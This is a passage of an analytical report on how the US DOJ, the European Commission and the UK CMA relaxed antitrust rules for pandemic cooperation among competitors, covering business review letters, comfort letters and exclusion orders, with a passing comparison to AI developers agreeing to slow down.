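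This probably saved a lot of time, since DOJ didn't have to work out the details of the project from documents. It also let DOJ keep checking on the project after issuing the letter. But the calls without officials carried the greatest risk, and for those DOJ depended mostly on the six promises.

Delrahim acknowledged that the expedited procedure was "necessarily less thorough" than an ordinary review, and he limited the letter to work arising directly from COVID-19. The distributors seem to have wanted more protection than a business review letter offers. They told DOJ that they were exploring further protections under the Defense Production Act and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, and called these protections vital.

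### AmerisourceBergen's request two weeks later

AmerisourceBergen was working with McKesson, Cardinal Health and others on the same federal effort, but it had not joined their request, so it needed its own letter. *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, by its chief legal officer, Chou (2020), quoted the immunity test from DOJ's first letter and offered the same six safeguards from the start, nearly word for word. DOJ answered in six days, one day longer than it took with the first group.

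Delrahim applied the same analysis to different facts. AmerisourceBergen dealt less in protective equipment and more in medicines. It dropped the two price-related activities from the first request, and DOJ noted that the company would not help the agencies with any price-specific terms.

The main new project was delivering hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were then trying against COVID-19, from the government's emergency stockpile. The government told AmerisourceBergen how much it would receive and where to send it, without revealing what it had told other distributors. The government gave the company the drug for free, and the company charged neither the government nor the health care providers. Delrahim (2020), in *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure*, described the company as "simply an instrumentality" that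 moved government property to places the government chose.

This was a much stronger case for immunity than Airbridge, where the distributors owned the goods and sold them to customers they largely picked themselves. The one gap was that AmerisourceBergen did not yet have a formal contract with FEMA or HHS. Delrahim relied instead on the other way to meet the test, a clearly defined federal policy, and cited the statute that governs the stockpile. A company could therefore claim immunity before it had a signed contract, which matters in an emergency when supplies have to be delivered before the paperwork is finished.

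AmerisourceBergen was also sending FEMA data for what the agency called a supply chain "control tower", a tool meant to show where medicines were at every stage from factory to patient. The company expected that only FEMA would see the detailed results and that distributors would receive general findings, such as which areas were short of a drug. The two sides were still negotiating a confidentiality agreement while the data was being sent.

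Delrahim also gave examples of what distributors might properly discuss without an official present. They could agree on which data fields to use in their reports, as long as they did not share the data itself. They could also compare their understanding of the Food and Drug Administration's emergency authorisations, so that they all followed the same rules. Neither discussion requires them to mention prices, customers or stock levels.

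In a footnote to the same letter, Delrahim wrote that he did not think AmerisourceBergen's plan involved any per se violation. To the extent that it did, he added, any decisions about prices or allocation would occur only at FEMA's direction. He did not suggest that the emergency alone would excuse such decisions. To divide a state, the two glove distributors would therefore have needed FEMA's instructions much more than evidence of a shortage.

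McDermott told clients that DOJ was open to companies working together without the government present to find "creative solutions", as long as they adopted adequate safeguards. That is accurate for companies already helping a federal agency. But the first of the six safeguards required all joint work to further government policy and efforts, so distributors with their own idea would have been wise to raise it with FEMA before discussing it with each other.

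## What else did the US agencies clear, and where did they draw the line?

After the two distributor letters, DOJ cleared four more projects through the fast-track procedure. It answered hog farmers in May 2020, makers of antibody drugs in July, an association of hair braiders in October and makers of plasma products in January 2021. DOJ's overview lists all six letters but would not include any issued after it was written.

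The distributors wanted to bring in more supplies, which antitrust law rarely discourages. The hog farmers wanted help killing animals they could not sell, and the hair braiders' association was recommending precautions that could mean fewer appointments. DOJ's answers to the farmers and the braiders are the best evidence of how it treated a fall in output. Of the six letters, the one to the hog farmers is the closest to a case of AI developers agreeing to slow down.

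### Culling hogs without agreeing how many

In April 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks among workers closed or slowed many US pork-processing plants. About 44 per cent of the country's pork-processing capacity was out of use on 29 April, according to the *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* from the National Pork Producers Council (2020), which represents hog farmers. Farmers could not wait for the plants to reopen, because they time their hogs to reach the right size just as a plant is ready for them, and hogs heavier than about 330 pounds no longer fit the equipment. The council forecast that farmers would have to kill about 700,000 hogs a week.

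Farmers generally did not know how to kill and dispose of so many animals. The council wanted to pass on information about methods and equipment and to help officials reach farmers who needed assistance. It was also taking part in discussions about central culling stations, which included circulating projections of how many hogs each could handle per day.

The crash in hog prices created the antitrust risk. Farmers were competing for scarce places at the plants still open, so each stood to gain if others killed some of their hogs. With 60,000 hog farmers in the country, a secret agreement would be hard to organise, but a national trade association could make it easier.

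The council answered that farmers would cull only hogs that no packer would buy, so the supply of marketable hogs would not fall. It added that farmers acting without coordination might kill too many. The first argument is convincing for a hog already too big for the plants' equipment. It is weaker for a 300-pound hog, which the farmer could still sell if a plant reopened soon enough. Farmers who guessed together when plants would reopen could easily cull too many hogs and raise prices.

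Delrahim (2020), in *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure*, dealt with the problem by separating the decision about how many hogs to cull from the decision about where to cull them. Each farmer would decide alone whether to cull and how many animals. A coordination centre at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) would then tell the farmer where to take them. Delrahim applied the immunity test from the distributor letters to this coordination because the farmers would be following a federal programme under USDA's supervision. He would apply the same test if a state veterinarian chose the place.

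DOJ therefore did not approve an agreed cut in output. USDA's involvement would probably not have protected such an agreement, because USDA was not choosing how many hogs to kill. In the distributor letters, DOJ had accepted that companies might allocate supplies among themselves if FEMA told them to, but it relied on the hog farmers to make the most sensitive decision independently.

Delrahim had little concern about the council telling farmers about culling methods, equipment or processors, even without USDA's direction. He would have been concerned if anyone in the industry had shared competitively sensitive information or used the project to arrange "output restrictions". He gave a similar warning about meat processors in particular. These packers buy farmers' hogs and sell the pork, so an agreement among them could hurt both farmers and shoppers. The council's backers included packers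 that owned hogs.

The council promised to prohibit any discussion of prices at meetings of competitors and to prevent profiteering. It also promised to stop the work when the crisis no longer seriously reduced processing capacity, which it hoped would take no more than about six months. Unlike the distributors, it did not offer to restrict access to data or to notify DOJ when the work ended. These omissions mattered less because the farmers were not planning to exchange sensitive data.

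A larger gap was that DOJ had no clear way to find out whether farmers were culling hogs they could have sold. Delrahim wrote that he understood the project would not be used to cull more animals than the plant closures made necessary. The council offered to work with DOJ on oversight, but neither specified what that would involve.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the letter under the title *Department of Justice Supports National Pork Producers Council's Ability to Combat Meat Shortage*, although the letter concerned help with killing hogs. An orderly cull could protect the later supply of pork because farmers who keep hogs they cannot sell have less room in their barns for the next ones.

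### Fewer appointments for hair braiders

DOJ came closer to accepting lower output in a much smaller case. The ecoHair Braiders Association had about 350 members, who made up fewer than 10 per cent of hair braiders in Minnesota and fewer than 1 per cent in any other state. Braiding carried an unusual risk of infection because several people often work on the same customer for a long time. The association wanted to advise braiders on following official health guidance, teach them the reopening rules and hold online question sessions on topics such as where to get face masks.

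In *Business Review Request from the ecoHair Braiders Association*, Delrahim (2020) acknowledged that braiders who followed the advice might temporarily offer fewer appointments to keep people in the salon apart. He still found the project unlikely to harm competition. The advice was voluntary, and the association would not punish members who ignored it. The online sessions would not cover prices, capacity or customers.

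Delrahim also compared the reduced service with what might happen without the advice. A salon that took half its usual customers would produce less than in 2019 but more than a salon that had to stay closed. He concluded that the advice could ultimately increase output and competition by helping braiders reopen sooner and more safely.

This reasoning goes further than the pork letter's, because here an association of competitors was recommending precautions that might reduce output. But each salon decided how many customers to take, and the association's members were too few to control the market. Delrahim did not have to consider an association that covered most braiders in a state or fined those who took too many appointments. He also declined to say whether the precautions were any good.

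### Sharing capacity for antibody drugs

The six antibody makers wanted to tell each other how much they could produce. The joint statement had distinguished similar data from harmless know-how. Monoclonal antibodies are copies of natural proteins that attack a virus or another target. Companies grow them in living cells, in steel tanks that hold 5,000 to 20,000 litres at the largest scale. Only a limited number of plants worldwide can make them at industrial scale, and preparing a plant for a particular antibody can take several months.

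Companies normally wait until a drug looks likely to succeed before preparing a plant to make it, but in 2020 they were reserving manufacturing capacity for drugs that might fail. Barnett (2020), a lawyer at Covington, warned in his *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* that these early commitments could make it harder to match scarce capacity with the drugs that worked.

Delrahim (2020), in *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK Expedited Business Review Request*, cited an estimate that Americans would need at least 25 million doses of a COVID-19 antibody. That was nearly half of the antibody doses sold in the country for all diseases in 2019. No company could have made that many alone, even if it had stopped making all its other antibody drugs.

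Suppose one company's drug fails in trials and another's succeeds. The first company now has tanks it doesn't need. If the second already knows what type they are and when they will be free, it can plan to use them before regulators approve its drug, and patients might get the drug months earlier. For this purpose, the companies could exchange:

- technical details of their plants, including when each would be available and who owned it;
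- the capacity each would consider making available for COVID-19 antibodies;
- technical information about their manufacturing processes;
- the sources and amounts of the raw materials they had available.

The companies could not share raw material prices, their production costs or their drug prices. They would also not share research plans, marketing strategies or their capacity for other drugs, and each would decide alone whether to invest in new plants.

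Barnett had asked to share each plant's "total potential capacity". When Delrahim quoted this, he added words in brackets that limited it to the capacity a company would consider using for COVID-19 antibodies. The limit mattered because some of the six companies also competed in treatments for asthma and leukaemia. A company that knew a rival's whole capacity could estimate how much of those drugs the rival could make, and could use that knowledge long after the pandemic.

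More COVID-19 antibodies could also mean fewer antibodies for other patients. Delrahim wrote that he would be concerned if the companies jointly agreed to move capacity away from other treatments to cut output or raise prices, or if such a move left competitors dividing up the treatments for a disease. He did not address a joint move meant only to produce more COVID-19 drugs, although it might hurt asthma patients just as much. A careful lawyer would have told each company to decide on its own whether to move capacity.

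The World Law Group (2020), a network of law firms, noted that this project, unlike the two distributor projects, involved no direct collaboration with the government. The companies were discussing demand with HHS, but no agency was directing the exchange. DOJ cleared it under the rule of reason without relying on immunity, so a federal sponsor was not essential. The clearance covered only information exchange, so an agreement to produce one company's drug in another's plant would fall outside the letter.

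### Common standards for plasma

The plasma companies accepted much closer supervision, although their exchange was less risky. Plasma is the liquid part of blood, and in people who have recovered from COVID-19 it contains antibodies against the virus. Blood banks were collecting this plasma under contracts with the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office of HHS, mainly so hospitals could give it directly to patients. Baxalta, Emergent BioSolutions, Grifols and CSL Plasma were each developing a treatment from the same kind of plasma.

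BARDA wanted all four companies to be able to use any leftover plasma, which required a single set of quality rules for the blood banks. Razi (2021), a lawyer at Simpson Thacher, explained in her *Request for COVID-19-Related Business Review Letter* that without shared rules, BARDA would have to assign plasma to particular companies in advance, and each company would have to certify separately that it met Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements.

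BARDA would write a first draft of the rules, and each company would send its comments only to BARDA. The companies would then discuss a combined version with a BARDA official and lawyers present. They could discuss technical matters such as sampling, testing, labelling, storage temperatures and the minimum level of antibodies, but not prices, how much plasma each collected or how much of its treatment each expected to make. They did not plan to discuss how BARDA would divide the plasma among them, and DOJ took no position on whether they could.

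Delrahim (2021), in *Request for COVID-19-Related Business Review Letter*, warned that rivals can sometimes misuse even purely technical information, for example by agreeing to cap quality. If the four companies agreed not to look for better plasma than the rules required, patients could end up with weaker treatments. He thought this unlikely because FDA regulations determined most of the rules. BARDA would also combine the comments itself, hiding which company had asked for each change.

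The distributors could talk without an official present as long as they followed their safeguards, but the plasma companies agreed not to communicate directly about the project unless BARDA was there. They also limited the information to employees who needed it and agreed to stop using it when their confidentiality agreement ended. The requirement that BARDA be present may reflect the work more than any change in DOJ's attitude, since four companies can settle a quality standard in a few scheduled calls, but five distributors can't manage planes arriving every day that way.

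### The six letters compared

| Applicants | Days from request to answer | Likely effect on output | Government role | Limits on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five medical distributors (April 2020) | 5 | More protective equipment | FEMA directs deliveries to hotspots and requests other help | Sensitive data goes only to the agency that asks |
| AmerisourceBergen (April 2020) | 6 | More medicines where patients need them | Government owns the stockpiled drugs and chooses where they go | Same as for the five distributors |
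| National Pork Producers Council (May 2020) | 7 | No agreed cut; each farmer decides how many hogs to cull | USDA tells farmers where to take the hogs | Culling methods and equipment, but no prices |
| Six antibody makers (July 2020) | 8 | More COVID-19 antibodies | HHS discusses demand but does not direct the exchange | Capacity for COVID-19 antibodies only; no costs or prices |
| ecoHair Braiders Association (October 2020) | Unknown | Possibly fewer appointments at first, then more as salons reopen | None | Health guidance and sources of masks; no prices, capacity or customer data |
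| Four plasma companies (January 2021) | 7 | More plasma available for treatments | BARDA drafts the rules and attends every joint discussion | Technical quality standards; no prices or volumes |

DOJ did not let the companies in any of these cases coordinate how much to produce or what to charge unless a federal agency made the decision. It was more flexible about sharing information, and let the antibody makers exchange figures on their own capacity because it expected them to use the figures to produce more. A supplier could also use those figures to hold back production, so DOJ had to judge what the companies would probably do as well as what they would share.

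DOJ was also willing to accept some reduction in output when each business decided for itself to cut back. A farmer could cull a thousand hogs and a salon could halve its appointments, and their trade associations could advise them on how to do so safely. DOJ's reasoning in these letters would not have covered quotas set by the associations.

### How often DOJ met the seven-day target

The first two approvals took five and six days, according to *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations*, by the law firm White & Case. The pork and plasma companies each waited seven days, and the antibody makers waited eight, perhaps because DOJ was missing some information at first. The pork producers' wait is counted from 8 May, the date on their request. Delrahim's letter to them also gives that date in its text, but a footnote says 3 May.

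The hair braiders' case is harder to reconcile with DOJ's statement that it completed all six reviews within seven days. In DOJ's letter on their request, Delrahim wrote that a seven-day review was "not appropriate", although DOJ had still tried to answer quickly. He did not give a reason or the date of the request. DOJ may have put the request in the slower category, for matters other than public health and safety, even though it concerned infection in salons.

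DOJ answered four requests within seven days of the date on each request and a fifth within eight, all far faster than an ordinary review. According to the National Law Review, DOJ issued five business review letters of all kinds in the first five months of 2020, more than in the previous five years combined.

These figures leave out the time companies spent preparing their requests. The plasma companies signed their confidentiality agreement on 19 November 2020 and wrote to DOJ on 5 January 2021, almost seven weeks later. They may have had other reasons for the gap, such as waiting for BARDA, but DOJ's seven days were a small part of the total. The pork producers moved faster and sent their request ten days after Trump's order on meat processing.

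### The FTC and unsuccessful requests

DOJ issued all six letters. It is unclear whether FTC staff published any opinions under the parallel procedure that the two agencies had announced together, so the evidence on speed covers only DOJ.

It is also unclear whether either agency refused a request, or whether any company withdrew one after speaking to officials. DOJ's list covers only the letters it issued, and all six were favourable. The applicants had removed most of the difficult questions before DOJ answered, by promising not to discuss prices or by letting each company set its own output. Companies that wanted to agree on quotas had good reason not to apply, since DOJ normally publishes both the request and its reply.

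## What did the European Commission allow?

The European Commission gave companies more freedom to plan production together than DOJ did in its six letters. In its Temporary Framework of 8 April 2020, it told makers of scarce medicines that they could coordinate which plant would make which drug, as long as this increased output. The same day, it sent a comfort letter to an association of drug makers that wanted to do this.

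The Commission had been stricter in the financial crisis that began in 2008. Monti (2020) recalled that Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, had spoken of the need for "tough love" and that the Commission had shown no sympathy for troubled firms that wanted to restrain competition. The Commission was softer in 2020, most likely because the drug makers wanted to produce more, whereas struggling firms in a recession often want to cut output until prices recover.

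### Shortages only

The framework covered cooperation to supply and distribute essential products and services that had become scarce, above all the medicines and equipment that hospitals used to test and treat COVID-19 patients. Companies from other industries could also take part, for example by converting a production line to make a scarce product.

The Commission acknowledged that the pandemic had also caused demand for some goods to collapse, but it offered nothing to the affected companies. It only reserved the right to extend the framework to other kinds of cooperation later. The framework would probably not have covered the American hog farmers, who had more animals than they could sell.

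### What a trade association could do

The Commission described two levels of cooperation. At the lower level, companies would give the sensitive work to an intermediary, which could be a trade association, an independent adviser or service provider, or a public body. The European Commission listed five things the intermediary might do:

- coordinate joint transport for raw materials;
- help identify essential medicines that might run short, given forecast production;
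- add up companies' production and capacity figures without passing on any one company's data;
- model demand in each member state and identify gaps in supply;
- share the size of those gaps and ask each company separately whether it could help fill them.

None of this raised antitrust concerns if the companies had sufficient safeguards, such as a rule that no company's individual data would flow back to its competitors.

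Suppose Italian hospitals need 100,000 vials of a sedative next month, and the manufacturers plan to deliver 70,000 between them. The association can announce a shortfall of 30,000 and ask each manufacturer how many more vials it could supply from stock or new production. The manufacturers learn the size of the shortfall but not how much stock their rivals hold.

The method works well when the offers add up to roughly the right amount. But it does not stop several manufacturers from switching to the sedative at once and leaving other drugs short. To prevent that, someone has to tell one of them to keep making its old product. The Commission dealt with such decisions at the higher level of cooperation, not in the five steps.

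### Coordinating production and stocks

At this level, rivals could exchange commercially sensitive information and coordinate which site produced which medicines. They could also adapt how they managed stocks and, potentially, how they distributed the products. The Commission acknowledged that such conduct would normally be problematic under EU competition rules. It accepted it during the pandemic on three conditions:

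- Companies had to design the cooperation to increase output in the most efficient way, and it had to be objectively necessary for that purpose, so as to address or avoid a shortage of essential products.
- The cooperation had to be temporary, lasting only as long as there was a risk of shortage or, in any event, during the COVID-19 outbreak.
- The companies could not go beyond what was strictly necessary to address or avoid the shortage.

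The first and third conditions resemble two of the four in Article 101(3), which require an agreement to bring a real improvement and to impose no unnecessary restrictions. The Commission did not repeat the other two, which require the agreement to give consumers a fair share of the benefit and to leave some competition in place. It may have thought that more medicine in a shortage obviously helps patients, and that a short project was unlikely to eliminate competition.

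Under the first condition, companies could not use the framework to justify cutting overall output, whatever their reasons. They could still make less of one product to make more of another, since the Commission expected that a rapid increase in scarce medicines might reduce production elsewhere. The two glove distributors would have had a harder case than the drug makers. If they divided a region between them, they would have needed to show that this brought hospitals more gloves, not just that it simplified deliveries.

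The Commission was less clear about what companies gained by meeting the conditions. It wrote that their cooperation either "would not be problematic" under EU law or would not be an enforcement priority, but it did not explain which assurance applied to which conduct. The first assurance is a view about what the law permits, while the second means only that the Commission would focus on other cases, so it offers little protection to a company sued by a customer.

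Companies had to document all exchanges and agreements between them and show these records to the Commission on request. This is a modest burden for a project with weekly meetings. The records give investigators something to check later and protect honest participants, who can show what they did and did not discuss.

### When a public authority asked for cooperation

If a public authority encouraged or coordinated the cooperation, the Commission counted this in the companies' favour. It also wrote that temporary cooperation in an emergency "is allowed" if authorities make an "imperative request" for it, for example to organise production and deliveries to keep health care for COVID-19 patients running.

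That sentence appears more generous than DOJ's immunity test, under which a federal agency also had to supervise the work. But the Commission did not define "imperative request". A company could be fairly confident that a written instruction from a health ministry qualified, but not that a minister's televised appeal to the industry did.

The Commission also warned companies not to use the crisis as cover for collusion or abusing a dominant position, including one the crisis had created. A company might, for example, become the only supplier with stock left. As examples of abuse, the Commission named charging prices above normal competitive levels and trying to obstruct increases in production. It also kept its leniency programme running, so a company that reported a cartel it belonged to could still get a lower fine.

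### Why comfort letters had disappeared

Comfort letters were once routine. They grew out of the old notification system of 1962, under which only the Commission could grant an exemption. By 1967, the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases, too many to take a formal decision on each, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). By the late 1990s, an exemption decision required a notice in 11 languages, consultation with a committee, and publication of the decision in the same languages.

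From the early 1970s, the Commission's competition department therefore sent letters instead, in which a director wrote that, on the information available, the agreement fell outside the ban or qualified for an exemption. By 1999, the Commission was sending 150 to 200 of these letters a year, and it closed over 90 per cent of notifications informally, either with a letter or by simply filing them.

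The Commission thought the letters had worked very well, although outsiders could rarely comment before it sent one. The letters also did not bind national courts, as the Court of Justice had held in 1980. The Commission objected mainly to the notification system under which it issued them. Companies were notifying large numbers of agreements, partly to block cases before national courts and authorities, and the Commission wanted to concentrate on the most serious infringements. It stopped issuing the letters when the notification system ended in 2004.

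The Commission kept two substitutes. It could issue a guidance letter on a novel legal question or decide on its own initiative that an agreement was lawful. CDE Almería's *Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust Informal Guidance Notice* (2022) reports that the Commission never issued a guidance letter under the 2004 rules because the criteria were too strict. *The European Commission’s comfort letters*, an article by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that the Commission used neither substitute in 2020 because the legal questions may not have been new, although the practical challenges were. For example, competition lawyers already knew why rivals should not normally discuss each other's spare capacity.

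The Commission therefore brought back the comfort letter for specific and well-defined projects that needed to start quickly and had an EU dimension. It would issue these letters "exceptionally and at its own discretion", so companies had no right to one. Companies could write to a dedicated mailbox, but the European Commission (2020) said in its press release that oral guidance was enough in most cases. It had been giving oral guidance for several weeks by 8 April, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EU Provides Guidance on Drug Supplies in the Wake of COVID-19* (2020).

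### The letter to Medicines for Europe

Medicines for Europe, an association of drug manufacturers, submitted its project on 6 April 2020 and received the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) two days later. Olivier Guersent, the head of the Commission's competition department, signed it.

The association was responding in part to a request from the Commission. On 2 April, Commissioners Stella Kyriakides and Thierry Breton had called on drug and chemical producers to raise capacity and work together. The Commission treated this request and its own steering role as reasons to approve the project. It did not rely on the rule about imperative requests, perhaps because the commissioners had invited companies to cooperate rather than ordered them to.

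The project concerned medicines that COVID-19 patients in intensive care needed in unusually large amounts because they were on ventilators. These medicines included deep sedatives, muscle relaxants, strong painkillers, drugs that raise blood pressure, and antibiotics. Hospitals and distributors could easily misjudge how much they would need.

The manufacturers planned to model demand, identify existing stocks and production capacity, and then move production and stocks to where patients needed them. They might also supply each other with active ingredients, the substances that make a medicine work. They would jointly identify the best sites for switching production or adding capacity, and keep adjusting production as shortages and surpluses appeared. The letter could also cover distribution.

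For example, if three manufacturers could each make both a sedative and a muscle relaxant, they could agree that two would make the sedative and one the relaxant. DOJ did not approve anything like this for the antibody makers.

In return, Medicines for Europe accepted four safeguards:

- Any drug manufacturer could join.
- The participants would keep minutes of all meetings and send the Commission copies of any agreements between them.
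- They would exchange confidential information only when this was indispensable. The association or an outside firm would collect company data and give participants only the totals, and the Commission would provide a "controlled forum" for any sensitive discussion that was still necessary.
- The project would end once the risk of shortages had passed, including the risk from a possible second wave of infections.

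The third safeguard leaves a practical problem, because totals do not show which factory could switch to making a scarce drug. The manufacturers would therefore have needed the controlled forum for some of their most useful decisions, and they could also have learned the most about each other there. The Commission promised to contribute to the forum's discussions, but it did not specify in its letter who from each company could attend or whether those people could later make pricing decisions.

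Opening the project to other manufacturers also reduced the risk that a few large companies would use it to control scarce ingredients and shut out smaller rivals. The comfort letter covered manufacturers that joined later, even if they did not belong to the association. AmerisourceBergen, by contrast, had needed its own letter from DOJ.

The letter did not cover any discussion of prices. The Commission also made it a condition that participants not unduly raise prices beyond what higher costs might justify. This went further than a ban on price fixing because it limited what each manufacturer could charge even when acting alone. But the Commission did not say how it would calculate a justified increase, so a manufacturer whose ingredient and transport costs were changing every week had considerable room to argue that its increases were justified.

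After consulting the national competition authorities, Guersent concluded that the project did "not raise concerns" under Article 101. He did not say whether it fell outside the ban or met the conditions for an exception, a distinction that the old comfort letters usually made. For the participants, the answer was still better than being told they were a low enforcement priority.

### Private meetings about vaccines

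A year later, the shortage was in vaccine production. The Commission's task force on vaccine manufacturing arranged an online event where vaccine developers could find companies with spare capacity, raw materials or other supplies. After six days of correspondence, the Commission issued its *Comfort letter* (2021), dated 25 March, to the two contractors organising the event, Ecorys and Sociedade Portuguesa de Inovação. Over 300 companies from 26 member states took part on 29 and 31 March, according to *COVID-19 vaccines upscale production matchmaking event* (Allan, 2021).

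Companies would hold 20-minute private meetings that neither the organisers nor uninvited companies could attend. Most participants worked at different stages of production, such as a developer looking for a factory to fill vials, and meetings between such companies carry a fairly low antitrust risk. But some participants were direct competitors, and nobody else would hear if two vaccine developers began discussing prices.

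The Commission responded by restricting what companies could tell each other. All participants had to limit the confidential information they shared to what was indispensable for solving supply problems. Direct competitors could share no confidential information about their competing products, including prices, discounts, costs, sales, customers and plans to expand. They also had to record the topics they discussed, and the organisers kept a list of which companies had met.

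The ban on discussing expansion plans could get in the way of the event's purpose. For example, two vaccine developers that wanted to share a new plant might have to discuss how much each intended to produce. If direct competitors thought such a discussion was indispensable, they had to ask the Commission for guidance at least 24 hours before having it. The Commission did not promise to answer within a set time.

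The letter covered the event but not the deals that might follow. Companies that agreed to make a vaccine together had to assess that agreement themselves or ask for further guidance.

Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Issues Second Competition Comfort Letter in Support of Pharmaceutical Cooperation* (2021) reports that the Commission published the letter on the day the event opened. The organisers had briefed participants on competition law at a webinar ten days earlier. Later in 2021, the Commission organised another event, for COVID-19 treatments, and announced that the principles in the second letter would apply there too (European Commission, 2021).

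### The withdrawal in October 2022

The framework had no end date. The Commission withdrew it on 3 October 2022 because the health situation had improved and supplies of essential products no longer appeared to be a problem, according to European Sources Online's *Withdrawal of Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2022). The European Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus* confirms that the activities described in both comfort letters had ended by then. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) counted only those two letters in the framework's two and a half years.

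On the day of the withdrawal, the European Commission adopted a revised notice that lets companies request a guidance letter, including in an emergency, when existing law does not answer their question clearly enough. In this notice, the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), the Commission promises only to do its best to tell applicants within a "reasonable time" what it intends to do. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) objected that even applicants who met the strict criteria were not guaranteed a letter. If Hausfeld is right that the legal questions of 2020 were not new, a project like the one by Medicines for Europe might not qualify for a letter.

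### How the Commission's approach differed from DOJ's

The Commission answered Medicines for Europe in two days, while DOJ's fastest answer took five. But the association had explained its plans before making its submission, and the Commission had asked for the cooperation, so the comparison somewhat overstates the Commission's speed. The Commission set no deadline for answering other companies, so a European company did not know when an answer would come or whether it would be in writing. An American company could plan around DOJ's seven-day target.

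DOJ was more open about its advice, since it normally publishes both the request and its reply. The Commission announced its letter to Medicines for Europe immediately but did not publish it until 29 April, three weeks after sending it, according to Arthur Cox's *COVID-19 Practical Considerations* (2020). Much of its other advice was oral. A phone call may have been enough for a company to start work, but it did not help a rival with the same question, and the public could not judge whether officials were being too generous.

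In the United States, FEMA or another agency worked with the companies while DOJ assessed the antitrust risk. In Europe, the Commission did both jobs, through different departments. This probably helped it act quickly, but it meant the competition department was reviewing projects that the Commission itself had requested or was hosting.

The two authorities also set different limits. DOJ let the antibody makers see each other's capacity but relied on each to make its own production decisions, so its clearance is the better precedent for companies that want to learn what their rivals can make. The Commission let drug makers plan production together, which makes it the better precedent for companies that want to agree on who makes what, but it wanted an intermediary to hide most of the individual figures and officials to steer the discussion.

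## How did the UK and other countries relax their rules?

In the last week of March 2020, British ministers suspended part of competition law for supermarkets, private hospitals and the Isle of Wight ferries, a step that neither DOJ nor the European Commission had taken. Companies in most other industries had to rely on a promise from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, that it would not act against necessary cooperation. The EU's national authorities jointly made a similar promise.

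Several supermarkets had asked whether they could work with competitors to keep food on the shelves, according to the law firm Bristows in *COVID-19* (2020). On 19 March, the government announced that it would temporarily waive certain competition laws for them. The CMA issued a short notice the same day, also titled *COVID-19* (2020), and said that fuller guidance would follow.

Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 bans anticompetitive agreements in the UK. It closely resembles Article 101 and has the same four conditions for an exception. EU competition law also still applied in the UK until the end of 2020, under the terms of its withdrawal from the EU.

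### The CMA's promise not to act

In its guidance of 25 March, the CMA (2020) wrote that it would take no enforcement action against temporary coordination between businesses that passed five tests. The coordination had to:

- be a suitable and necessary way to prevent a shortage or secure supplies;
- clearly serve the public interest;
- help consumers;
- address a critical problem caused by the pandemic;
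- end once that problem no longer required it.

DOJ and the FTC had promised only to take urgent conditions into account. The CMA's wording was firmer and covered any industry, including transport for key workers. But each company had to decide for itself whether its plans met the CMA's criteria. Two supermarkets might agree that their plan would prevent a shortage and still be unsure whether it was "clearly" in the public interest.

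The CMA was willing to accept less choice for shoppers. Suppose two pasta makers agree to drop their slow-selling shapes so that their machines can make spaghetti all day. Shoppers lose some variety but find more pasta in the shops. The CMA said necessary coordination of this kind was highly unlikely to harm consumers, as long as the smaller range was needed to avoid a shortage.

The CMA also gave examples of conduct it would not tolerate. A large retailer could not shut smaller rivals out of a joint effort to secure supplies. A dominant company could not use its position to charge far more than normal, even if the crisis had made it dominant. Companies whose sales had fallen could not agree to keep prices high, and companies working together on a justified project could not extend it to products the pandemic had not affected. Rivals could not exchange information on future prices or business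 strategy unless the crisis made this necessary. Two days later, ministers were stricter in their order, which banned supermarkets from sharing any information on prices or costs.

The rest of the guidance dealt with what the law allowed, which is a different matter from what the CMA would choose to investigate. The CMA went through the four conditions for an exception and explained how it would read each one during the pandemic:

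| Legal condition | The CMA's reading in March 2020 |
|---|---|
| The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | Making essential goods available to the public, key workers or vulnerable people is enough |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Likely if the agreement avoids or eases a significant shortage |
| It contains no restriction that is not indispensable | The main question is whether the companies could reasonably think the cooperation necessary, given the time they had to consider alternatives |
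| It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products | Competition should continue wherever possible, for example on price if companies have to share capacity figures |

The third reading, of "indispensable", probably helped companies most. That standard is hard to meet, because a lawyer with six months to study the problem can usually think of a less restrictive plan. The CMA accepted that a manager who had to fill shelves within days could not be expected to find one.

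A company that relied on the exception still had to prove in court that it met all four conditions. Judges could take the CMA's guidance into account, but the CMA could not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

The CMA could not issue a formal clearance either. It offered informal advice on its enforcement priorities when a matter was critically important and companies and their lawyers were genuinely uncertain, but only as far as its staffing allowed and with no deadline. A British company with a difficult project therefore had no equivalent of DOJ's seven-day procedure. The CMA later withdrew the guidance because circumstances had changed.

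### Ministers' power to exclude agreements

The Competition Act lets the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, exclude agreements from the Chapter I ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". An exclusion can cover a single agreement or all agreements of a certain description. It can also be retrospective, so the law treats the ban as never having applied.

If an agreement falls within an exclusion order, the companies don't have to show that its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. They only have to check that the order covers them. Ministers answer to Parliament for the decision to set the ban aside.

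Ministers had rarely used the power before the pandemic. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted only four earlier orders in 20 years, on subjects such as warships and weapons, in *A summary of the government's response to date, 14 May 2020* (2020). Ministers then made five orders in about five weeks, and two more later. The start and end dates come from the government's memoranda to Parliament and its public register, *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*.

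| Order | Start | Cooperation covered | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 28 March 2020 | Supermarkets, their suppliers and logistics companies | 8 October 2020 |
| Health services in England | 28 March 2020 | Contracts between private health care providers and the National Health Service (NHS) | 29 July 2021 |
| Isle of Wight ferries | 28 March 2020 | Operators crossing the Solent, the strait between the island and the mainland | 29 July 2021 |
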